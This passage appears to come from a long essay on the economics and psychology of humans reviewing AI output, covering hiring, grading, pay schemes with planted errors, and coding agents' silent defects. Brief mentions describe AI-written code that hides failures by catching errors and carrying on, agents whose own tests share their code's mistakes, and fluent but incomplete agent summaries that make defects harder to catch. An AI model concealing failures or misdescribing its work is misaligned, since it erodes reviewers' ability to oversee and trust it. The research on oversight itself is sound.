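Collins points out that the 85%-accurate system would have made fewer mistakes than the recruiters in the first three groups if nobody had reviewed its recommendations. Over 100 applications, it would have made about 15 mistakes, while the recruiters using it made about 26. They must have replaced at least 11 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, plus one more for every mistake they fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the image of people asleep at the wheel, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation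 would have been right 85% of the time.

The group with the nearly perfect system behaved similarly. They had read that its recommendations were "almost always correct", but still got about 15 in 100 applications wrong. Experienced recruiters gained about 11 points and inexperienced ones about 17. Experienced recruiters may have trusted their own judgement more, but the difference could be due to chance.

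The experiment leaves out part of a recruiter's job. Dell'Acqua mentions that some applicants tailor their CVs to get past screening software, which a person might catch. The applications in his experiment contained no such tricks, and he told the recruiters to ignore everything except maths.

### Does a reviewer improve the result?

Adding a reviewer can make decisions less accurate, though employers usually assume it can only help. For a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer raises accuracy only if they fix more errors than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the reviewer can wrongly override up to about 9% of its correct answers before lowering overall accuracy. This limit is lower for a more accurate AI, which makes it harder for a reviewer to help. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%, or one correct answer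 in 200.

This depends on the reviewer's opinion replacing the AI's. If an objection only sends the case to someone else for a fresh look, a mistaken objection wastes some time but may do no other harm.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

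People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A company that compares its AI-assisted reviewers only with unaided staff will probably find that the combination works well, and won't notice if the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high.

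When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same method for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

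Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People identifying birds could often see which of the AI's answers were wrong. Those trying to spot fake hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

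These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and most used systems that made many more mistakes than the ones this problem usually involves. As AI improves, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel review task. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so an employer can't use the averages to predict what will happen in a particular office.

People still do some work better without AI. When Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues had teams look for errors in research papers, human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams, which in turn found more than AI-led teams.

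### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that average accuracy treats all errors alike, while in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors may be extremely harmful. They don't conclude that people should stop working with AI. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worthwhile if they prevent the worst mistakes, but the research on rare targets gives little reason to assume that they will. To find out, an employer would have to count severe errors separately, with and without review.

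There may also be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge. Someone who loses a job or a university place may reasonably want a human to be answerable for the decision, however accurate the scores are. That is a reason to have someone who can explain and reverse decisions, but it doesn't require them to glance at every score beforehand.

Another reply is that people may have information the AI lacks. One of the Greek teachers asked whether an AI could allow for a student's absence through illness, and others mentioned learning difficulties and abuse at home. Three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations about AI grading concerned moral or personal matters of this kind, and a quarter concerned technical limits.

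A study of radiologists provides better evidence that such knowledge helps. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

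People can have useful knowledge and still combine it badly with an AI's opinion, though some do this better than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that how much radiologists gain from AI depends partly on their ability and partly on their calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. An employer could therefore choose reviewers partly by testing whether they know when they are likely to be wrong.

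Knowing the student can also make a mark less fair. A teacher who knows about a student's illness usually also knows the student's name, and may grade differently because of the name. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered an experiment to measure this effect. It will also compare teachers who grade without AI, teachers who only have access to it, and teachers who receive trained AI guidance. The earlier experiment had no group that graded without a proposed mark, so it couldn't show whether teachers would have done better alone.

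With essays, it is hard even to tell whether the human or the AI is more accurate. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading AI systems on more than 750 student essays. The systems matched the degree class given by human markers only about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst work. These results seem to favour giving a human marker the final say, but the test used human marks as the standard, and essays have no answer key that could show when the human marker was wrong.

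AI marking may not save teachers much work if they have to check the marks, because reading an essay closely enough to catch a wrong mark is most of the work of marking it. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that British universities and colleges that tried AI marking found that keeping academics in control was harder than expected and might save no time in the long run.

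Schools could limit such close reading to a random sample, and treat the average of several teachers' independent marks as the fair mark. Employers could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the AI and its reviewer had both rejected. This would take some interviewing time, but it would give employers information they now lack about the people they turn away.

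## Paying people to check an AI that is nearly always right

Paying people for correct results gives them little financial reason to check an AI that is nearly always right. An employer might still pay this way because they usually can't see how carefully someone checks the AI's output. Suppose a clerk earns 1 euro for each correct letter that goes out, and the AI gets 99 letters in 100 right. The clerk can earn 99 euros per hundred letters without reading any of them, and reading them all would add at most 1 euro.

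Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises their result as showing that stronger AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as errors become rarer. A firm may then delay adopting the AI, use it without a reviewer, or choose a less reliable system, although a good AI with an attentive reviewer would produce the best results.

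The reviewer in this argument knows how often the AI is wrong and reasonably decides that checking isn't worth the effort. The decision doesn't come from fatigue, complacency or bias. Training wouldn't change it unless it made checking easier.

Economists have found similar effects in models of other jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) points out that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so employers must pay more to prevent shirking. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a problem that arises even if errors don't become rarer. In its model, careful work always succeeds and minimal work sometimes fails. To motivate careful work, the pay for success must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the chance that minimal work fails.

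Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes minimal work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, so the extra cost of being careful grows. If that cost rises from 2 to 3, and minimal work fails one time in five, the pay required for careful work rises from 10 to 15. A firm may then settle for a low-effort, low-paid job even when careful work would create more value.

### Why paying for accuracy fails

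Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend Bastani and Cachon's result to a wider range of pay schemes. Their model has four parts:

- p is the probability that the AI's output is wrong.
- e is the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1, which the employer can't observe. At 0, the reviewer submits the AI's output unread.
- q(e) is the probability that the reviewer corrects an output if it is wrong. It rises with effort, though with diminishing returns, and reaches 1 at full effort.
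- c(e) is what the effort costs the reviewer, in the same units as pay. Each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

The AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e corrects it with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer fails to correct it, so its accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The reviewer knows p and the pay rule, and chooses the effort that maximizes expected pay minus the cost of that effort.

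Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output, and the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning that only average pay matters to them. A little more effort raises the chance of a correct output by p times the slope of q(e), written q′(e). The reviewer keeps adding effort until the extra pay no longer exceeds the extra cost:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The p appears because effort makes a difference only when the AI has made an error. If errors become ten times rarer, R must be ten times larger to sustain the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under every linear scheme, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants.

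For example, if q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the equation becomes e = Rp. An effort of 0.5, which corrects half of the AI's errors, requires R = 50 when p is 1% and R = 500 when p is 0.1%, though it costs the reviewer only 0.125 per item. When p is 1%, the employer pays an average of 49.75 per item to a reviewer who makes this effort and 49.50 to one who does nothing, a difference of only 0.25.

An employer who already pays 5 per item could make the whole payment depend on the output being correct, but the checker's effort would then be only 0.05.

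Random spot checks don't solve the problem. If the employer checks 5% of outputs and pays only for correct ones among those, R has to rise from 50 to 1,000 to keep effort at 0.5. Average pay is again 49.75 per item. The employer saves on finding out which outputs are correct, but the AI got nearly all the spot-checked outputs right without help, and the employer pays the reviewer for those too.

### A loophole in the general result

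Employers could use a more complex scheme than a fixed price per correct output, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers. Yin and colleagues prove a weaker bound for any rule that bases pay only on whether outputs are correct and never reduces pay when more of them are. A risk-neutral reviewer's expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), which grows much more slowly than 1/p. When p falls from 1% to 0.1%, log(1/p) rises by half, while 1/p rises tenfold. Expected pay must still grow without limit as errors become rarer.

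But the proof requires a single pay rule to sustain the effort at every value of p. An employer who knows p can tailor the rule to it. Suppose p is 1% and the employer pays about 82 for a batch of 100 outputs if all are correct, and nothing otherwise. The reviewer in the worked example would again choose an effort of 0.5, but the employer would now pay only about 0.50 per item on average.

This works because a batch of 100 outputs has a good chance of containing an error, so the reviewer's effort has a good chance of affecting the payment. The batches must grow as errors become rarer, to 1,000 outputs when p is 0.1%. The employer must also find the right answer to every item in a batch, which is very difficult if the errors are subtle. And a reviewer who made the agreed effort would go unpaid for about 39% of batches, which few people would accept. These problems make the scheme impractical,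 rather than the obstacle in the theorem.

Both bounds also depend on pay never falling below zero. If the employer could fine the reviewer 50 for each wrong output, the reviewer would choose the same effort as under a payment of 50 for each correct one. The fines would average only 0.25 per item, and a small fixed wage would make up for them. But at p = 0.1%, the fine for a single mistake would have to be 500. Employers can threaten dismissal instead, but what a person loses by being dismissed is limited, and the employer has to discover the error first.

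### Bonuses for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the ordinary items and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images, but mainly to test and train screeners rather than to determine their pay.

Write r for the share of items with a planted error and b for the bonus. More effort now earns money whenever an item is planted, so the reviewer adds effort until

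r × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With the same q(e) and c(e) as before, effort equals rb. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5. The reviewer corrects half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item, whatever p is.

The table compares ways of sustaining an effort of 0.5. It leaves out any fixed wage and the cost of checking or preparing items.

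| What the employer pays for | Average pay per item, p = 1% | Average pay per item, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct output | 49.75 | 499.75 |
| Each correct output in a 5% spot check | 49.75 | 499.75 |
| Each batch of 1/p outputs with no errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each planted error corrected, with 5% planted | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The difference can determine whether a firm has a reviewer at all. When p is 1%, an effort of 0.5 prevents one wrong output in every 200 items. That effort costs 0.25 per item, so it is worthwhile if a wrong output costs the firm more than about 50. If the firm pays for each correct output instead, checking is worthwhile only if a wrong output costs at least about 10,000. When the cost of a wrong output is between those two figures, checking is worth having, but paying for correct outputs makes it too expensive.

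Even with planted errors, checking is less worthwhile when the AI makes fewer mistakes. When p is 0.1%, the same effort prevents one wrong output in 2,000, so the bonuses are worth paying only if a wrong output costs the firm at least about 500.

The employer must also choose how many errors to plant. Each planted item takes up the reviewer's time with a question the employer can already answer, but planting more allows smaller bonuses. Yin and colleagues derive the best rate for a data-labelling problem where the aim is to estimate an average. If base pay is 1 per item, the bonus is 10 and preparing the errors costs almost nothing, their formula gives a rate of about 9%.

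### What could go wrong with planted errors

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise a planted error before they check the item. They could then collect the bonuses and approve everything else unchecked. A partial clue does less damage. Reviewers' effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking item is planted. If they put this at 4% instead of the true 5%, effort in the worked example falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

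Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. The employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave signs of tampering. Or the employer can reuse real AI mistakes that somebody corrected. These look natural, but reviewers might remember them or share lists of them.

A collection of old mistakes includes only those that somebody caught, so it lacks the subtle errors that got past every earlier reviewer. Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that planting errors mainly helps people find others of the same type, so an employer who plants old mistakes might pay for months of careful checking and still miss the subtlest errors.

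The model also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Many of Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode correct recommendations, so this assumption is unrealistic for some jobs. If reviewers only have to reject suspicious outputs, not correct them, they can collect every bonus by rejecting everything. A sensible employer would therefore also include items known to be correct and reduce the bonus when reviewers reject them.

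Another assumption is that a reviewer who makes a full effort will always find the error. Some reviewers miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them, and a bonus might make them look at the output for longer without changing their verdict. Planted errors could still be useful for revealing this, because the employer would then know to provide better tests or hire someone else.

Finally, the model assumes that people respond to average pay. A risk-neutral reviewer would treat a 5% chance of earning 10 and a 1% chance of earning 50 alike, because the average is the same. But at 50 items a day, the first means two or three planted errors a day and the second means one every two days. Frequent small bonuses seem more likely to hold people's attention, and they are also better for reviewers who dislike risk. Either scheme would give more regular feedback than real errors, which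 would appear about once in 20 working days if p were 0.1%.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on existing data, including a survey of Americans' reactions to the candidates' messages after the 2020 election. They used simulated reviewers instead of people to correct a predictive model's errors. The simulation assumed that reviewers put in exactly the effort the theory predicted and corrected each error with probability q(e). The aim was to estimate an average or another statistic within a fixed budget. The new method matched the precision of the comparison methods with about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on protein data.

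These savings assume that reviewers behave as the theory predicts. Yin and colleagues also simulated reviewers who underestimated by a fifth how likely an ordinary item was to be planted, and others who made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. The method still did better than the alternatives. But the simulated reviewers always responded to bonuses to some extent, and an employer would mainly want to know whether real ones do. A trial could settle this fairly cheaply by paying half the reviewers for catching planted errors and the other half the same average amount regardless of performance. The researchers would then recheck a random sample of ordinary items to see how many real errors each group had missed.

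### How rare must errors be before checking isn't worth it?

An employer who can get people to check still has to decide whether checking is worth the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates this for a short financial brief with nine figures. Checking them all takes 27 minutes, and dealing with a wrong figure that reaches the client takes 600 minutes. If a share p of the drafts contain an error, a full check saves 600p minutes on average, so checking is worth the time when p is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

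The calculation assumes that a full check finds every error, which is reasonable when each figure has a published source. If a check found only half the errors, the break-even rate would double to 9%. Looking for subtle errors that are hard to find can therefore be a worse use of a reviewer's time than looking for easy ones that do the same harm.

Lijo gets a much lower threshold from a different model, in which reviewers can stop partway through. If a draft contains an error, it takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and an error that escapes is again counted as a loss of 600 minutes. Some checking is worthwhile whenever p is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. The first few minutes are the most productive, because the longer a reviewer searches without finding an error, the more likely it is that there isn't one. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when p is 10%, but less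 than a minute when p is 1%.

In this model, as long as p stays above 0.85%, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. A more accurate AI shortens the checking but doesn't lower that figure. Making errors easier to find does lower it. If finding an error took 1 minute on average instead of 5, the figure would fall to 0.17%. The exact numbers depend on how detection improves with time, but employers have a reason to spend money on making outputs easier to check as well as on a more accurate system.

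Either calculation requires the employer to know the error rate. Lijo points out that a few clean drafts prove very little. An employer needs about 67 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%, and 352 to be equally confident that it is below 0.85%. If the auditors miss subtle errors, as the reviewers did, even a perfect record could be misleading.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. The same bonus might therefore persuade one reviewer to check carefully while a slightly less able colleague still approves everything.

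### An AI reviewer does the arithmetic

Lijo tested some of his predictions using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. It checked briefs that another Claude model had drafted from company filings. Each draft had either no error or one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its instructions said that each lookup would use 3 minutes and that a missed error would lose 600.

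When the reviewer received the true error rate, it nearly always made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above the break-even rate, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked every line.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong, when 30% were. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, no wrong figures reached the client. Based on the stated times, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

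Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It used one AI model, whose instructions stated the costs. People may not do this arithmetic even when they have the numbers. Most of Vicente and Matute's volunteers estimated their AI's error rate quite accurately and still followed its wrong advice.

The planted errors also varied in difficulty. When the reviewer made at least one lookup, it corrected 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company, which appeared twice in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds of error. An employer who planted mostly duplicates would overestimate how well reviewers catch other errors. Lijo had planned to compare how often the reviewer caught planted errors and the drafter's own mistakes, but the drafter made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs.

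For the same reason, a separate test found no benefit from review. The reviewer fully checked all 20 drafts and had nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

### Knowing where the AI is weak

Bastani and Cachon would prefer instead to make AI predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Knowledge at Wharton explains that people can then focus their checking where errors are likely, which makes the checking cheaper to reward.

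Suppose that in the worked example the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but all of its errors fall in one identifiable tenth of the work, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewer then needs to check only that tenth. Even with ordinary pay for correct outputs, an effort of 0.5 requires R = 5 on only those items. Averaged over all the work, the employer pays about 0.48 per item instead of 49.75, and the reviewer still corrects half of all the errors.

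This is a much better idea than choosing a less reliable AI to keep people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, showed that under some conditions an employer who wants human effort may invest less in the AI's reliability. In the worked example, effort is cheap for the employer when the system is wrong 10% of the time on everything. But at an effort of 0.5, half of the errors still get through, so 5% of the final outputs are wrong, compared with 1% for an AI with a 1% error rate and no reviewer.

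It is hard to arrange work so that an AI's weaknesses are predictable. A firm could send an AI only invoices in a format it has handled well before, and give unusual contracts to people. It is much less clear how to divide up work in which the AI occasionally misreads an ordinary instruction. The firm would also have to keep auditing a few items from the nine-tenths it considers safe, since an update to the AI could introduce errors there that nobody would otherwise be looking for.

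## Silent defects in code written by an AI agent

Better pay may persuade people to check an AI's work, but it doesn't help them know what to check. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers nearly always did some checking of their own, yet failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. The function that ignores refunds was one of six faulty functions in the experiment.

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 took part, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Participants could submit the function only after it passed a set of automatic checks. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

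In each round, one of the agent's functions was correct, one had a silent defect, and one had a blatant defect that failed the checks. The order varied between people, but each person had the same order in both rounds. Between rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts to study.

### Most failures came from checking the wrong thing

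Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | All attempts (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk tied to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
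| Resolved it after these steps | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Resolved it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

According to the main text, both remaining fixes came from reading and editing the code by hand, but according to a figure caption, one came from a general check.

In 23 of the 43 failed attempts, the participant made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code. In six, they relied on the required checks alone. In five, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

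Choosing what to examine was therefore the hardest step. Only 40 of the 71 attempts got past it, while about seven in eight of the remaining attempts got past each later step. The exact counts depend on judgement. Two researchers who independently classified a sample of the messages and tests agreed only 75% of the time.

The refund function shows why the choice matters so much. Here are three tests a programmer might run on it, with amounts in euros:

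| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

A test can expose a defect only if correct and faulty code give different answers. Rerunning a supplied example that contains no refunds can't do that, and neither can adding a cancelled charge. The third test takes no longer to run than the others, but the programmer has to think of it.

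Other studies also suggest that programmers check AI-written code. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 programmers had an AI write most of their code, and 11 of them examined it by hand during the checking stage. Other programmers stop checking once the result looks right. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), four engineers used a coding agent to copy data between spreadsheets. Most read the agent's plan carefully, but once the new spreadsheet looked correct, they left the code as it was. Afterwards, none could say how many functions it contained. Four people are too few to show how common this is.

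### Six defects with very different catch rates

The overall catch rate of 39% is an average over six defects that differed greatly in difficulty:

| Task | What the faulty code did | Defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from any further class they attended | 3 of 12 |
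| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put waiting-list requests in order | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

A different set of six defects could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%. The researchers hadn't expected catch rates to vary so much between defects, because they hadn't seen this in their pilot. They randomised the tasks and accounted for them in the main comparisons, but the 39% doesn't estimate how often programmers catch silent defects in general.

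The hardest defect to find was a one-character error in the code, which used "less than or equal to" where it should have used "less than". To expose it, a programmer has to test a class that ends exactly when the next one begins. Tests with two overlapping classes or two classes an hour apart will give the right answer. The refund defect may have been easier to find because most people know what a refund should do to a balance.

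Defects were also far more common in the experiment than they are in the work of a good agent. Two-thirds of the functions were wrong when the agent delivered them, and one-third had a silent defect. People would probably miss a larger share of defects if they were rarer. But people might also try harder with code their employer is about to release than with a laboratory exercise.

Researchers planted all six defects, and real agents may make different mistakes. *AIRA* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI-written code, argues that such code tends to hide failures, for example by catching an error and carrying on as if nothing had happened. None of the six silent defects was of this kind. To find such a defect, a programmer would need to make something fail, such as a database connection, and see whether the code reports it. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying natural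 errors by current agents in larger projects.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

Some participants asked the agent to look for mistakes or write the tests. One said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." This can catch careless slips, but the agent's tests may share any misunderstanding in its code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests match what they wanted.

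*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by agents writing engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agents' own records showed that the code and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. The study covered only failures, so the figure doesn't show how often agents' checks work.

A separate AI reviewer may do better, depending on what it must know to spot the defect. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time. When the code broke an industry rule that nobody could infer from the code alone, such as how to divide an insurance premium over part of a year, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the rule and the model. These rates are rough because each experiment used only five functions, but a reviewer,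 human or AI, can't object to a broken rule that they don't know about.

### Confidence gives little warning

Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. Of the 43 ratings that followed a failure, 34 (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 after successes and 4.12 after failures. On the back-to-back classes, where 11 of 12 people failed, it averaged 4.08.

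Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect is a good reason to believe you were thorough. The ratings were also of little use for comparing people, because some people give higher scores than others.

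Kaufman and Murali (2026) report a similar problem in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope programmers can review AI-written assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code. To test whether programmers can judge such assertions, Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, ten functions each. Every function came with an AI-written assertion, which was correct half the time, and the programmers judged whether it described the function properly.

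The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, compared with 2 for the ideal reviewer in the earlier example. Rarity can't explain the misses, because half the assertions were wrong. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

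One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for this function raised a false error if the first list contained a repeated number. Only 10% of programmers spotted the mistake, while 92% recognised the correct assertion. On another function, most programmers wrongly rejected the correct assertion, so they did not accept every assertion.

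Natural-language explanations of the assertions didn't help overall, although the researchers had predicted they would. Programmers did worst when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions. They were right 54% of the time in that case, compared with 63% without an explanation. This difference could be due to chance, but programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. They were also significantly more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none. An agent that adds a fluent but incomplete summary of its code could therefore make a silent defect harder to catch.

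Older AI models wrote these assertions and explanations. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but programmers would not necessarily find the remaining mistakes easier to recognise.

The two experiments gave different results on whether skill matters. In the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience affected accuracy. The first experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the statistical evidence for its result is modest (p = 0.041). The tasks also differed. To resolve a defect, participants in the first experiment had to write a useful test and repair the code, which probably takes more skill than judging one line. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

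### Time, pauses and the burden of checking

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect and testing the code again. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had nothing to repair, but they still took longer when they caught an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they missed one (97 seconds). Careful thought therefore seems to explain part of the five-minute difference, but perhaps not most of it.

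An employer couldn't use a minimum time to identify good checking. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the back-to-back classes, which almost everyone got wrong, and 6.1 minutes on the refunds, which most people got right.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants with smart glasses and a sports watch. In the pooled data, people who caught a defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the number of times their gaze settled per minute was higher for the defect they caught, and the other differences were no longer significant. Heart rate and breathing measures didn't distinguish success from failure, and the pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use.

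Pauses in typing were more informative. People spent 62% of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking of a test, although the logs can't show that.

This complicates another 2026 experiment, in which Fan and colleagues measured the work of checking AI-written code. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper, 60 people did three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistance or none. The AI made them faster and more accurate and reduced their overall workload, but gave them more to check. Fan and colleagues' index of verification load combined failures, pauses, rewriting, switches between activities and the time until the code first compiled. It partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue over the session.

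Pauses count as a burden in that index, but in the experiment with silent defects they were associated with success. If a toolmaker changed its assistant to reduce pauses, programmers might feel better but catch fewer defects. Fan and colleagues' tasks had known right answers and lasted one session, apart from a small follow-up the next day, so they don't show whether months of checking would wear people down.

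*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), however, found that AI assistance made understanding code more demanding, whatever the size of the code or the programmer's experience. Participants had to follow the code and compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the AI also saved people the work of writing code, which may explain why their total workload fell. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described checking results line by line because "I'm accountable for it".

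Neither workload experiment shows how many more silent defects a programmer misses when tired. To find out, researchers could plant comparable defects early and late in a working day and measure programmers' fatigue at both times.

### Does a visible failure make people look harder?

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users before the experiment, and one said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers expected a blatant defect to have a similar effect on the next task.

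Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct function came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that one success is enough to restore their trust.

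This explanation is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the 9% catch rate. Participants caught 39% of silent defects before the blatant one and 50% afterwards, a modest improvement that could easily be chance with 24 attempts. If a correct function merely restored people's usual trust, their catch rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%.

Something else probably lowered the rate in that group. The 11 attempts came from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers. Their silent defect was always the last task of the round, when they may have been tired or keen to finish, although half of the other group had it last too. Bad luck could also have contributed. With a 39% chance of catching each defect, a group would catch at most one of 11 about 3.5% of the time, and more often if people who miss one defect tend to miss their other one too.

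Together, the two groups caught 13 of 35 silent defects (37%) after a visible failure. The paper gives this rate as 40%, but either figure is about the same as the rate before the failure, so visible failures produced no overall improvement. The researchers cautiously suggest that visible failures may have a real, short-lived effect, but an employer shouldn't rely on an occasional crash to keep programmers alert.

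### Why people did better in the second round

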